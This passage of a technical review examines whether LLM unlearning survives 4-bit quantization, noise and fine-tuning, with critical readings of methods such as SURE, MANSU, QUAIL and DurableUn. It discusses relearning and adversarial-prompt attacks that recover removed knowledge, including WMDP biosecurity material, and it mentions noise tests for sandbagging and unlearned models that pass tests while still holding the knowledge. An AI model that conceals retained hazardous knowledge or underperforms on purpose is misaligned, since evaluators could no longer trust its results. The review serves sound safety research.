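Scores based on probability have a similar problem. Unlearning can push the probability of a correct token down to, say, one in a million. If noise damaged a Qwen model so badly that all of its roughly 152,000 tokens became equally likely, that probability would rise to 6.6 in a million. This would look like a more than sixfold recovery, but the probabilities of other unlikely tokens would rise too. A rise counts as recovery only if the correct answer becomes more likely relative to plausible wrong answers.

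Choosing the best result from many noisy models also inflates the score. One measurement by Tice and colleagues covers 500 combinations of noise level and random draw. If 500 models guessed independently on 100 four-option questions, the best would typically score about 38% by luck, a ratio of 1.5 to the expected 25%. The effect would be smaller for the real scores, which aren't independent because each sweep uses the same random numbers at every noise level. It is still a bigger concern for an unlearned model than for the ordinary models in the table, because a lucky gain of a few points changes the ratio more when the starting score is 25%. Choosing the noise level and random draw on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half avoids this problem.

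A noise test can also fail to detect knowledge that is still there. Tice and colleagues point out that their method works only if noise is more likely to disrupt sandbagging than the ability being tested, and that harder tasks may depend on more fragile abilities. As with pruning, noise strong enough to break the unlearning on MUSE or TOFU might also erase the implanted facts.

The step size therefore matters. With the bin width used earlier, 4-bit rounding changes a weight by about 0.00024 on average, which is between the second and third of the hundred noise levels in the sweep. A sweep in steps of 0.001 would skip that range. By the hundredth level, σ is 0.01 and the noise is about as large as a typical weight in the Llama models that Sadhu and colleagues measured, so a model that answers nothing correctly at that point may have stopped working altogether.

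## Unlearning methods designed to survive compression

Most attempts to make unlearning survive 4-bit rounding make larger changes to the weights, because a small change can leave a weight in the same rounding bin and so be erased. Large changes across the whole model would damage other knowledge, so these methods usually change only a small part of it. Other methods simulate rounding during unlearning, or look for weights that can be changed slightly in any way without undoing the forgetting.

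### Larger edits in fewer places

Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, short for Saliency-Based Unlearning with a Large Learning Rate, in the same paper as their quantization results. SURE first measures the gradient of the forget loss for each module of the target model, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. A large gradient suggests the module strongly affects the model's output on the forget set. SURE then runs an ordinary unlearning method but updates only the 1%, 5% or 10% of modules with the largest gradients. Its learning rate is between 5e-5 and 2e-4, 5 to 20 times the usual rate.

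The table gives 4-bit scores on the Harry Potter books, without SURE and then with it. For comparison, the 4-bit retrained model scored 13.6 on recitation, 24.1 on forget-set questions and 62.0 on retained questions.

| Base method | Recitation | Forget-set questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 17.9 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 4.8 | 51.9 → 46.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 75.6 → 16.4 | 34.6 → 28.4 | 51.3 → 35.5 |
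| NPO + retain loss | 66.0 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 53.2 → 43.2 |
| NPO + KL | 70.9 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 36.9 | 50.4 → 34.9 |

SURE almost stopped quantization from restoring recitation. For gradient ascent with the KL term, the recovery fraction at 4 bits fell from 86% to 4%. The results on questions were much less consistent. With NPO and the KL term, the SURE model scored 36.9 on forget-set questions at 4 bits, about the same as the 4-bit target's 36.8. At full precision it scored 37.8, well above the retrained model's 28.9. The model had stopped reciting the books but could still answer questions about them at either precision.

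Part of the drop in scores on retained questions is misleading, because the scores without SURE were high only after rounding had undone the unlearning. At full precision, SURE lowered retained scores by 1.5 to 10.9 points for three methods and raised them by 5.1 points for the fourth.

Some of the damage was outside the retain set. With SURE, gradient ascent with the retain loss fell from 6.7 to 0.0 on factual trivia and from 35.1 to 0.2 on truthfulness, both at full precision. The 0.2 may be a fraction mistakenly reported in a column of percentages, since the truthfulness test is multiple choice and guessing would score roughly 20%. Even then, the model would be doing no better than guessing.

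Zhang and colleagues warn that SURE is very sensitive to its settings. They searched 45 combinations of learning rate, retain weight and module threshold, so anyone using SURE on a new forget set would probably need a similar search.

### Adapters merged before rounding

Abitante and colleagues make larger edits using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train adapters. They freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices, A and B. When unlearning is finished, they merge the product into the original weights:

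$$W=W_0+\frac{a}{r}BA$$

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and a is a scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA allows higher learning rates than ordinary fine-tuning, and the team used 1e-4 and 7e-4. They round the model only after merging the adapters, so the rounding applies to the complete edited weights. The main experiment in *DurableUn* instead rounded the adapters separately.

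The best result was for gradient ascent with the KL term on Books. The LoRA model scored zero on forget-set questions at both full precision and 4 bits, and its 4-bit score on retained questions was 50.3, compared with 44.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. A forget-set score of zero isn't necessarily ideal, since even retrained models score above zero.

On News, unlearning with LoRA removed very little knowledge. At full precision, the four LoRA models still scored between 48 and 60 on forget-set questions, compared with 63.7 for the target model. With NPO, LoRA also removed less of the memorized wording than ordinary fine-tuning did. For NPO with the retain loss, using LoRA instead of ordinary fine-tuning raised the recitation score from 26.9 to 46.4.

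These experiments hardly test whether LoRA prevents recovery, because the team's ordinary unlearned models didn't recover the forgotten knowledge at 4 bits either. LoRA's clearer benefit is that rounding often did less damage to the models' other knowledge. For NPO with the retain loss on Books, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on retained questions with LoRA and 50.2 without it.

If LoRA does help, the reason may be that its edits are coordinated rather than larger. Abitante and colleagues argue that LoRA concentrates the edit, but the product BA changes nearly every weight in the matrix, and they don't measure how large those changes are. The changes are highly coordinated because they are all built from a few shared directions. As the earlier calculation showed, a coordinated edit can survive rounding even when each change is much smaller than a bin.

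### Choosing layers

Ranjan and colleagues choose whole layers in a method called FOM-UL. They score each layer ℓ by

$$\mathrm{Sig}(\ell)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\ell}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\ell}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

FOM-UL gives a layer a high score if changing it would strongly affect the forget set but not the retain set. SURE selects modules using only the forget set, so it can select one that matters just as much for other knowledge. FOM-UL starts with a few high-scoring layers and adds the next best one whenever the model still recites too much of the forget set. Its objective combines a forget loss, a retain loss and a term that pushes the model's answers away from its original ones.

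The test of FOM-UL on TOFU used Llama-3.2-1B and scored recitation from 0 to 100. FOM-UL lowered the original model's score from 58.0 to 12.4, but the score rose to 20.4 at 8 bits and 24.4 at 4 bits, so rounding to 4 bits restored about a quarter of the recitation that unlearning had removed. SURE combined with NPO went from 16.0 to 24.2 at 4 bits, slightly better than FOM-UL. FOM-UL kept more utility at 4 bits, scoring 20.4 on the retain set compared with 18.0 for SURE, although it had scored 29.0 before rounding.

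At least some of the paper's other results are probably copying errors. Every method has exactly the same average scores on BBC news articles as on the Harry Potter books, and the original model also has the same scores on a third dataset. Texts this different would not normally produce identical results.

According to the paper, FOM-UL took 20 minutes on Llama-2, compared with four hours for gradient difference, and trained 7 million weights. A single layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 has about 200 million weights, so the method must have trained only a small part of each selected layer.

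### Enlarging every change to the size of a bin

SURE, LoRA and FOM-UL make large weight changes more likely but don't require any particular weight to change by a given amount. MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), which Sadhu and colleagues introduced with their WMDP experiments, sets a minimum size for weight changes. It has three stages.

1. MANSU estimates which parts of the model produce the right answers to forget-set questions. It compares the model's internal activity when the prompt contains the right answer and when it contains a wrong one, then estimates how much each internal connection contributes to the difference. The five feed-forward blocks with the highest totals become the *circuit* that MANSU will edit.
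2. It unlearns by gradient ascent on the circuit alone, with a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions on MMLU questions. It skips weights with high Fisher information, which are the ones that matter most to retained knowledge.
3. After training, it finds every weight that changed by less than a set minimum δ and enlarges the change to δ in the same direction.

For Llama-3.1-8B, δ is 8.4e-4. MANSU trains for at most 30 steps at a learning rate of 1e-6, so a weight can move by only about 3e-5 before the last stage. That stage must therefore enlarge nearly every change at least 28-fold. All the edited weights end up moving by the same amount, whether training barely changed them or pushed them consistently in one direction.

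An appendix says instead that the last stage resets changes below the minimum to zero. With so few steps and such a low learning rate, that would delete almost the entire edit. The equation and the pseudocode both enlarge these changes, so the team probably did that.

Sadhu and colleagues say that the minimum change, δ, guarantees a new stored value for weights near zero, which they estimate make up 65% of the circuit. But a change must be at least as large as the bin to guarantee this, and δ is only 70% of the narrowest bin width. If the weights are spread evenly within their bins, a change of δ would move about 70% of the weights in the narrowest bins across a boundary, and a smaller share in wider bins. Their sensitivity test includes a minimum equal to the narrowest bin width, which produced slightly more forgetting and a lower MMLU score.

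On Llama, MANSU reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 0.763 to 0.430, and rounding to 4 bits lowered it further to 0.390. Accuracy also fell at 4 bits in the other seven combinations of model and dataset in the main results. The MANSU team interprets this as rounding amplifying the erasure, but it could equally be ordinary damage from rounding, since they didn't test the original model at 4 bits.

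Ordinary NPO did almost as well on the same test. It reached 0.443 at full precision and 0.423 at 4 bits, with an MMLU score of 0.563 compared with MANSU's 0.573. The paper describes NPO as achieving half of MANSU's forgetting, but these scores differ by only a few questions. In this case, at least, forgetting survived quantization without a required minimum change.

The results on MUSE are even weaker evidence about the minimum. All five ordinary methods that edited Llama's weights already scored below 0.02 on the forget set at 4 bits, so there was no recovery to prevent. MANSU scored 0.003 there, but its utility score on the same benchmark was only 0.006.

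It is uncertain how much other knowledge MANSU removes. The main table shows a loss of 0.030 on MMLU, which exceeds the paper's own limit of two percentage points, but other parts of the paper give the loss as 0.075 and 0.115. In a table that varies the minimum change, the MMLU score and the loss add up to the original 0.603 in every row except the one for the main setting. That row lists a score of 0.573 and a loss of 0.115, but a loss of 0.115 would mean a score of 0.488. Accuracy on biology questions whose answers the model was supposed to retain also fell, from 0.763 to 0.523.

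Even the largest of these losses is much smaller than Proposition 1 predicts. With the paper's numbers, changing 3.2% of the weights by 8.4e-4 should raise the retain loss by about 90, enough to destroy the model. MANSU avoids the most sensitive weights, which would reduce the damage, but the gap is another sign that the proposition greatly overstates how much large edits harm the model.

### A margin on the model's outputs

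Mishra and Mehreen try to make the edit larger indirectly. Their method, QUAIL, adds a term to gradient ascent with the retain loss that compares the outputs of the unlearned and target models on the forget set. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}=\operatorname{mean}_{k}\,\max(0,\;m-d_k)$$

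For each possible token k, d_k is the distance between the unlearned model's logit and the target model's, and m is a margin of 0.5. The term therefore penalizes every logit that has moved by less than 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen argue that moving the logits this far requires weight changes large enough to cross bin boundaries.

Tiny changes to many weights can add up to a large change in a logit. The penalty term also doesn't require forgetting. Adding 0.5 to every logit would reduce the penalty to zero without changing the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. A model could also satisfy the term by making the correct token more likely, although the gradient-ascent term would work against that.

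The MUSE News results do not support the claim that QUAIL preserves forgetting. Without QUAIL's new term, the unlearned model scored 24.4 for recitation at 4 bits. With the term, scores across ten settings ranged from 24.2 to 37.0, and only one was below 24.4. The 4-bit target scored 36.2, so several of the QUAIL models had recovered almost everything.

Mishra and Mehreen single out a setting whose privacy leakage was close to zero at full precision, though the model still scored 26.1 for recitation. At 4 bits, recitation rose to 35.0 and privacy leakage was −99.8, the same as for the target. In a second experiment, on tweets labeled as true or false, the unlearned models scored slightly higher than the target on the forget-set measure, so they had forgotten nothing that quantization could restore.

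### Rounding during unlearning

*DurableUn* includes rounding in the objective directly. At each step, the method of Khan and Sohel measures the forget loss twice, once with the current weights θ and once with a 4-bit version Q(θ):

$$\mathcal{L}=-L_f(\theta)-\alpha L_f(Q(\theta))+\lambda L_r(\theta)$$

L_f and L_r are the ordinary prediction losses on the forget and retain sets, so minimizing the whole expression makes the model worse on the forget set at both precisions. The setting α controls how much the 4-bit version counts.

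Rounding makes training difficult because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for an update. The method uses a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which calculates the loss with rounded weights but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. The first 100 training steps omit the 4-bit term, and α then rises gradually.

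On TOFU, the forgetting survived quantization, but the model also lost almost all its knowledge of the authors it should have remembered. With α at its highest value of 3, forget-set accuracy was 0.040 at full precision and 0.044 at 4 bits. Retain-set accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.521 for ordinary gradient ascent.

Both scores dropped abruptly between α = 1 and α = 1.5. At α = 1, retain accuracy was 0.317, but the model still scored 0.275 on the forget set at full precision. At α = 1.5, both scores were below 0.05, and raising α further made almost no difference. On MUSE News, the objective had already caused the same collapse at α = 1, with scores of 0.035 on the forget set and 0.036 on the retain set.

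Khan and Sohel award a "durability certificate" to any model whose forget-set accuracy stays below 0.05 at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A model that answers nothing correctly would pass. The 8-bit condition also excludes no method, because every method has a doubtful score of 0.000 at that precision.

They conclude that strong forgetting, good utility and resistance to 4-bit rounding are incompatible, at least among the configurations they tried, but their own results appear to include an exception. They ran SalUn, one of the methods in their adapter test, three times with its published settings, and one run earned the certificate. Retain accuracy averaged 0.581 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.021, and their conditions required at least 0.50. The certified run therefore almost certainly met all three conditions.

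The collapse may come from the objective rather than from rounding, because the objective has two gradient-ascent forget terms and neither has an upper limit. Raising the retain weight λ to 5 at α = 2 stopped the model from forgetting at all, which Khan and Sohel take as evidence that no setting lies between collapse and failure to forget. A fairer test would replace both forget terms with a loss whose gradient shrinks once the model has forgotten, as NPO's does.

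### Flatter solutions

The objective in *DurableUn* protects against one particular disturbance. *Sharpness-aware minimization* aims at any small change to the weights. Applied to unlearning, it minimizes the forget term of the usual objective at the worst point within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\leq\rho}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\epsilon)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

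At each step, the method finds the direction in weight space that would most quickly undo the unlearning of the forget set, moves the weights a distance ρ that way and calculates the gradient there. It then goes back to the weights it started the step with and updates them using that gradient. Each step needs two gradients, which roughly doubles the computation for training on the forget set.

A rough calculation, which is not from any of these papers, suggests that making the unlearned solution flat over a wider region would require a larger edit. The target model remembers the forget set, so the region around the unlearned model where forgetting holds cannot reach the target model. If unlearning is to hold up within a distance of 0.05 in every direction, the edit must therefore be longer than 0.05. Sadhu and colleagues measured whole-model edits of about 1.2e-6 per weight, which is a total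 distance of about 0.11 across 8 billion weights.

Four-bit rounding moves such a model by about 21 in total, much farther than 0.05. If the errors are effectively random, they move it only about 0.00024 in any one direction. Sharpness-aware minimization would then amply protect against movement in the worst direction, but it gives no guarantee about the combined effect of small movements in all the other directions, which depends on the total curvature.

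Random noise during training deals with total curvature more directly. Lang and colleagues, in work at ICLR 2026, found that simpler optimizers often make unlearning more robust to both quantization and fine-tuning. Some of these optimizers use only the sign of each gradient. Others calculate no gradient and instead compare the loss after small random changes to the weights:

$$g=\frac{L(\theta+\mu u)-L(\theta-\mu u)}{2\mu}\,u$$

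Here u is a random direction drawn from a normal distribution and μ sets the size of the change. Averaged over many directions, this estimate is the gradient of the loss for a model with noise added to its weights. The optimizer therefore favors weights for which unlearning survives noise. The estimates are much less precise than ordinary gradients, so Lang and colleagues also combine these updates with ordinary gradient updates.

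KUDA and MASC, two unlearning methods from 2026 that were not designed for rounding, still largely preserve forgetting at 4 bits, although MASC's forget-set scores partly rise again on MUSE News. Together with NPO's result on WMDP, these results make it unlikely that a method has to be designed for rounding to withstand it.

### Passing the test without removing the knowledge

A 4-bit quantization test is less informative about an unlearning method built to pass it. Normally, if a model still fails to answer after its weights are rounded, that is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because rounding might have exposed any that remained. But if the method has made the edit large enough to survive rounding, the model would fail to answer whether or not the knowledge was still there.

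In the example of the model that learned a novelist was born in Lisbon, suppose unlearning only taught it to refuse questions about her. If the weight changes that cause the refusal were then enlarged until they crossed bin boundaries, the model would also refuse after 4-bit quantization, but "Lisbon" could still be stored in weights that unlearning didn't change.

A model unlearned with SURE can pass one test and fail another. With NPO and the KL term, the model's recitation score on Books stayed close to the retrained model's after rounding, but its score on forget-set questions matched the target model's. The larger edit suppressed the exact wording more durably but left the facts available.

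The same problem applies to *DurableUn*, which trains on a simulation of the rounding it later uses as a test. The problem is less serious for sharpness-aware minimization and the simpler optimizers, which aren't fitted to a particular set of bins. But these methods could also produce a refusal that is very hard to disturb.

Relearning would be a more independent check, because fine-tuning can move the weights in directions that rounding doesn't. Few relearning results exist for these methods, and Sadhu and colleagues, Mishra and Mehreen, and Abitante and colleagues did not test it. Khan and Sohel report that, after unlearning with ordinary gradient ascent, 50 steps of fine-tuning raised forget-set accuracy to 0.436, compared with 0.262 after 4-bit rounding. This suggests that rounding exposed only part of what the model could regain, unless the fine-tuning text itself taught some of the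 answers.

Ranjan and colleagues tried adversarial prompts, which are written to get around a model's defenses. The prompts recovered forgotten content in 11.6% of cases for FOM-UL and 16.5% for SURE with NPO. These results are useful evidence about suppression, but prompts can only bring out what the model can still express with its edited weights.

### Checking the circuit

Sadhu and colleagues anticipate the objection and offer a separate check, *circuit attribution divergence* (CAD). It repeats the first stage of MANSU on the unlearned model and measures how much the contribution of each connection in the original circuit has changed:

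$$\mathrm{CAD}=\frac{\sum_{e}|s_e(\theta)-s_e(\theta')|}{\sum_{e}|s_e(\theta)|}$$

Here s_e is the estimated contribution of connection e, θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one. A value of 0 means nothing in the circuit has changed. The paper takes a value near 1 to mean that the circuit has been dismantled, and a value above 1 to mean that some contributions have changed sign. To rule out general damage, it also requires activity outside the circuit to have changed little.

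CAD would be 1 if every contribution fell to zero, but also if every contribution doubled, so the formula doesn't support that reading of the values. The measure shows that the circuit works differently, which could mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model now uses it in another way.

MANSU's own results show that CAD can be a poor measure of actual forgetting. The table gives CAD and accuracy on WMDP, where chance is 0.25.

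| Model and subject | Original | After MANSU | After MANSU, 4 bits | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biosecurity | 0.763 | 0.430 | 0.390 | 1.143 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.533 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 1.097 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 0.477 | 0.323 | 0.313 | 1.118 |
| Qwen, biosecurity | 0.803 | 0.617 | 0.581 | 1.089 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.560 | 0.307 | 0.274 | 1.041 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 0.537 | 0.497 | 0.464 | 1.053 |

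CAD is above 1 in every row, yet Qwen still answered 50% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, only four points fewer than before. If its circuit had been dismantled, most of the knowledge must have been available elsewhere. The paper notes that Qwen models may store some facts in their attention modules, which MANSU neither edits nor includes when it chooses a circuit.

A high CAD also does not rule out recovery after rounding. Gradient ascent on Qwen gave a CAD of 1.057 for chemistry, but 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0.237 to 0.293. That model would have failed the second requirement, because activity outside the circuit had changed greatly.

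CAD also responds to edits outside the circuit. Unlearning with five randomly chosen layers instead still gave a CAD of 0.743. An estimated contribution depends on both the signal and how later layers use it, so an edit to later layers can change the estimate without removing anything from the circuit. The paper reports values of only 0.03 to 0.05 for LUNAR, a method that redirects activations, so CAD does stay low for some edits that leave the circuit alone.

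Like the 4-bit test, CAD is closely tied to how MANSU works, because MANSU edits the same blocks that CAD then measures. CAD would be stronger evidence of removal if models with high CAD values also resisted relearning, or if a search of the whole unlearned model found no new circuit producing the right answers.

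## Whether compression tests and fine-tuning tests agree

Several teams have compressed and fine-tuned the same unlearned models, and fine-tuning usually brought back more knowledge than compression did. Quantization often changed nothing, while a short fine-tuning run restored much of the hidden knowledge. None of these studies clearly shows a model whose knowledge came back after quantization but not after fine-tuning, although one set of results hints at this.

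### Rounding and fine-tuning side by side

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, compared the two kinds of test most directly. They unlearned WMDP's biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B separately with NPO and with their own method, RepSelect, which weakens the strongest directions in each update because these also affect ordinary text. The table gives the average per-token probability of the correct answer, in percent, on 95 questions. Each fine-tuning result is the highest score in ten passes through the data.

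| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit rounding | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on related WMDP facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |

Fine-tuning on related facts produced the highest score in every column, and Sondej and colleagues conclude that no attack was stronger for any method. For RepSelect, this fine-tuning nearly doubled the answer probability, while rounding changed it by at most 0.1 points. The team also designed a fine-tuning attack that changes only the directions RepSelect edits, and it reached only 2.7.

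The NPO results are harder to interpret because 4-bit rounding also damaged the original model. Before any test, the NPO model scored 2.3 points below the original. At 4 bits, its score rose by 0.3 and the original's fell by 1.3, so the gap shrank to 0.7. The gap was 2.0 after fine-tuning on related facts and between 2.4 and 2.6 in the other three tests. The recovery fraction compares each unlearned model with an original model that had the same treatment. By that measure, rounding undid about 70% of NPO's effect and fine-tuning undid about 13%.

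This result hints that rounding can reveal something relearning misses. The difference is 1.6 points on 95 questions, from one model, so it may be noise.

NPO had also unlearned very little. Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved a small, fixed distance from the original model's. Under this limit on side effects, the five established methods left an answer probability between 0.136 and 0.160, compared with 0.160 without unlearning, so rounding had almost nothing to recover. When the team raised the limit thirtyfold, the established methods still scored above 11% after relearning, but there are no rounding results for those models.

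A different NPO model from the same study would have been a better candidate for rounding, but the team didn't report what rounding did to it. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 0.139, compared with 0.495 for the original model. When the prompt began with five other questions and their answers, its accuracy was 0.511 and the original's was 0.517. The examples didn't contain the tested answers, so nearly all the knowledge was still in the weights.

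### How the ranking of methods changes

Fan and colleagues applied twelve unlearning methods to WMDP and then fine-tuned the models in two ways. Related fine-tuning used the forget set for 100 steps. Unrelated fine-tuning took 250 steps on solving math word problems (GSM8K), classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), or judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They quantized only the NPO and RMU models, so there is no ranking of all twelve methods across quantization and both kinds of fine-tuning.

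For these two methods, the results on Qwen2.5-14B depend strongly on the choice of test. The table gives accuracy on WMDP, where chance is 0.25 and a lower score means less knowledge came back.

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Quantization | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning on MNLI | 0.70 | 0.35 |
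| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |

RMU does much better than NPO after unrelated fine-tuning, but NPO does better after fine-tuning on the forget set. Fan and colleagues also count RMU as more robust to quantization. However, their quantization results don't really rank the methods, because neither model recovered forgotten knowledge at lower precision, and RMU's fall from 0.32 to 0.29 could be ordinary damage from rounding.

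The NPO results are the clearest case of a language model that passes a rounding test while still holding the knowledge. Fine-tuning on MNLI, which contains no biosecurity material, raised accuracy by 34 points, as much as fine-tuning on the forget set did. The model scored 0.72 on MMLU before fine-tuning, so it had not simply lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. But it had lost the ability to write out solutions, and scored zero on GSM8K. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task may have reversed both this general damage and the forgetting at the same time.

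In the study's standard set-up, unrelated fine-tuning used 8,000 examples in total, 20 times the 400 used for related fine-tuning, but it barely changed the results for RMU.

The wider comparison on Llama-3-8B shows a similar reversal. Among methods with no special protection, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO generally withstood related fine-tuning better than RMU or training the model to refuse, but after unrelated fine-tuning, RMU did better than NPO on multiple-choice questions. A model's resistance to adversarial prompts followed its resistance to related fine-tuning more closely than its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning.

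The same team found that 4-bit rounding revived NPO's forgotten knowledge on MUSE Books, but they report no fine-tuning tests on that benchmark. The comparison therefore lacks the benchmark on which rounding works best.

Fine-tuning was also the most effective attack that Che and colleagues tried, and it usually needed no more than 16 steps. The same models tended to be vulnerable to pruning and to fine-tuning on unrelated text, but the attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers formed a separate pattern. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that testing with data close to the forget set measures something different from disturbing the weights in general.

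### Rounding and relearning on 150 models

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) put the largest set of models through both tests in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They used eight methods to produce 150 unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each meant to forget 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They then quantized the models to 4 bits or fine-tuned them for one pass through the forget set (about 13 updates).

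Their aim was to compare 20 measures of unlearning, so they report how stable each measure was instead of how much knowledge came back. Stability under quantization, Q, and under relearning, R, are

$$Q=1-\frac{|b-a|}{|a|+|b|},\qquad R=1-\frac{|u-r|}{|u|+|r|}$$

Here a and b are a model's scores before and after rounding. The gains from relearning are u for the unlearned model and r for a retrained model given the same fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that rounding did not change the score, or that the unlearned and retrained models gained equally from relearning.

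For overlap with the correct answer, the average Q was 0.934 and the average R was 0.203. For the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, they were 0.996 and 0.234. Rounding barely changed either measure, but relearning affected the unlearned models very differently from the retrained one. Lee, Kim and Jo report that the unlearned models regained their answers much faster than the retrained model learned them.

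The formulas exaggerate the contrast, though. If rounding lowers a score from 0.40 to 0.35, Q is 0.93. If relearning adds 0.09 to the unlearned model's score and 0.01 to the retrained model's, R is 0.2. The changes of 0.05 and 0.09 are much closer than the two stability values suggest.

Q also counts a fall the same as a rise. At 4 bits, overlap with the correct answer fell in many of the models that still worked well, which Lee, Kim and Jo attribute to poorer writing. Averaging can also hide a large change in one model. If one model in seven had jumped from 0.3 to 0.8 while the others stayed the same, Q would still be about 0.93. These results make widespread recovery after rounding unlikely on TOFU, but they don't rule it out for particular models.

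The team proposes a measure called the *unlearning depth score*. To compute it, they run the target model on a question but replace the activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the target model can still predict the answer, the unlearned model's activations must carry the knowledge. The score ranges from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the retrained model.

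This score was stable in both tests, with Q at 0.968 and R at 0.900. Models trained by a simple method to reply "I don't know" scored only 0.04 to 0.25 before either test, so they still contained most of the knowledge. Relearning apparently brought this knowledge out in the models' answers without greatly changing what the score measures.

Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that developers could use the score instead of running rounding and relearning tests on every model. The score's stability alone doesn't justify this, because a measure that gave every model the same number would also be perfectly stable. They would need to show that models with high scores recover less knowledge after rounding or relearning.

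### Teaching and revealing

Fine-tuning can restore an answer by undoing the edit that hid it or by teaching the model the answer again. Rounding the model's weights does not teach it anything, and for this reason *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, calls quantization a "target-data-free stress test". The quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, so the benchmark keeps anything related to the forget set out of that sample. Its relearning test trains the model on related information but never on the questions and answers used for scoring, and the number of examples and training steps is fixed in advance.

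Sondej and colleagues distinguish teaching a model new facts from revealing facts it had kept in much the same way. They fine-tune on half of the WMDP facts and test on the other half, following a procedure by Deeb and Roger in which learning one half helps little with the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% from Deeb and Roger's work. The split doesn't remove every benefit of extra training. When Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on related facts, before any unlearning, its score still rose from 16.0 to 16.8.

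A retrained model is a stronger control because it shows how much a model learns from the fine-tuning itself. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues used one with small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They tried to make the models forget 500 unusual pictures of airplanes, then fine-tuned them only on the retain set. After several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50%, so the unlearned models had not learned to recognize those pictures from the retain set.

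Fan and colleagues' related fine-tuning has no such control. Training on the forget set raised RMU from 0.32 to 0.79, while unrelated tasks raised it to 0.36 at most. The forget set may have taught the model some of the answers, or it may have undone RMU's edit more effectively than the unrelated tasks did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

A recovery after rounding is easier to interpret than one after fine-tuning, but a failure to recover is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. Rounding changes the weights once, without using the forget set. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and on related text those adjustments may move the model back towards the hidden knowledge.

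Sondej and colleagues found some evidence that fine-tuning works in many of the same directions as ordinary unlearning, where it can reverse the edit. They identified the directions in which the model's activations vary most when it reads the forget set, then measured how much of each change to the weights lay along the top 50. The share was 34% for a fine-tuning attack, 33% to 41% for four established unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect. There is no particular reason to expect rounding errors to line up with those directions. The overlap doesn't prove that relearning works by reversing the edit along these directions, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood.

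Because the tests differ, a model could also, in principle, pass a relearning test and fail a rounding test. This is most likely for models trained to resist fine-tuning, just as methods fitted to the 4-bit test are the most likely to pass that test with the knowledge intact. TAR, for example, builds resistance by simulating fine-tuning attacks during unlearning. In Che and colleagues' experiments, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points. But the model wrote so poorly that its resistance had little practical value, and the team did not test rounding.

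### Distance from the target model

If relearning moves an unlearned model back to weights that hold the knowledge, a model that has moved farther away should be harder to restore. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this by measuring the distance between the target and unlearned models:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\theta_{\text{unlearned},i}-\theta_{\text{target},i}\right)^2}$$

Unlearning methods that moved the weights further from the original model generally resisted relearning better. The researchers also mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions to see whether accuracy collapsed at any intermediate mix. Methods that produced a collapse also tended to resist relearning, but distance was the more reliable predictor. A method that produced a collapse but moved the weights only a short distance was less resistant than methods that moved them a long way.

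Two methods then increased the distance deliberately. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tuned the model on the retain set to repair the damage. The other trained the model to move away from the target while keeping its performance on the retain set. Both made the model far more resistant to relearning than earlier methods did, which suggests that distance, or something that comes with it, is a cause of resistance. Both also lowered accuracy on new images.

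Rounding the same classifiers restored none of the forgotten accuracy, even in some models that unlearning had changed so little that fine-tuning restored almost all of it. As the number of bits fell, accuracy on the forgotten pictures stayed where unlearning had left it until the models collapsed at around 8 bits. It then jumped to 100% in most cases, but only because the collapsed models labeled every picture an airplane.

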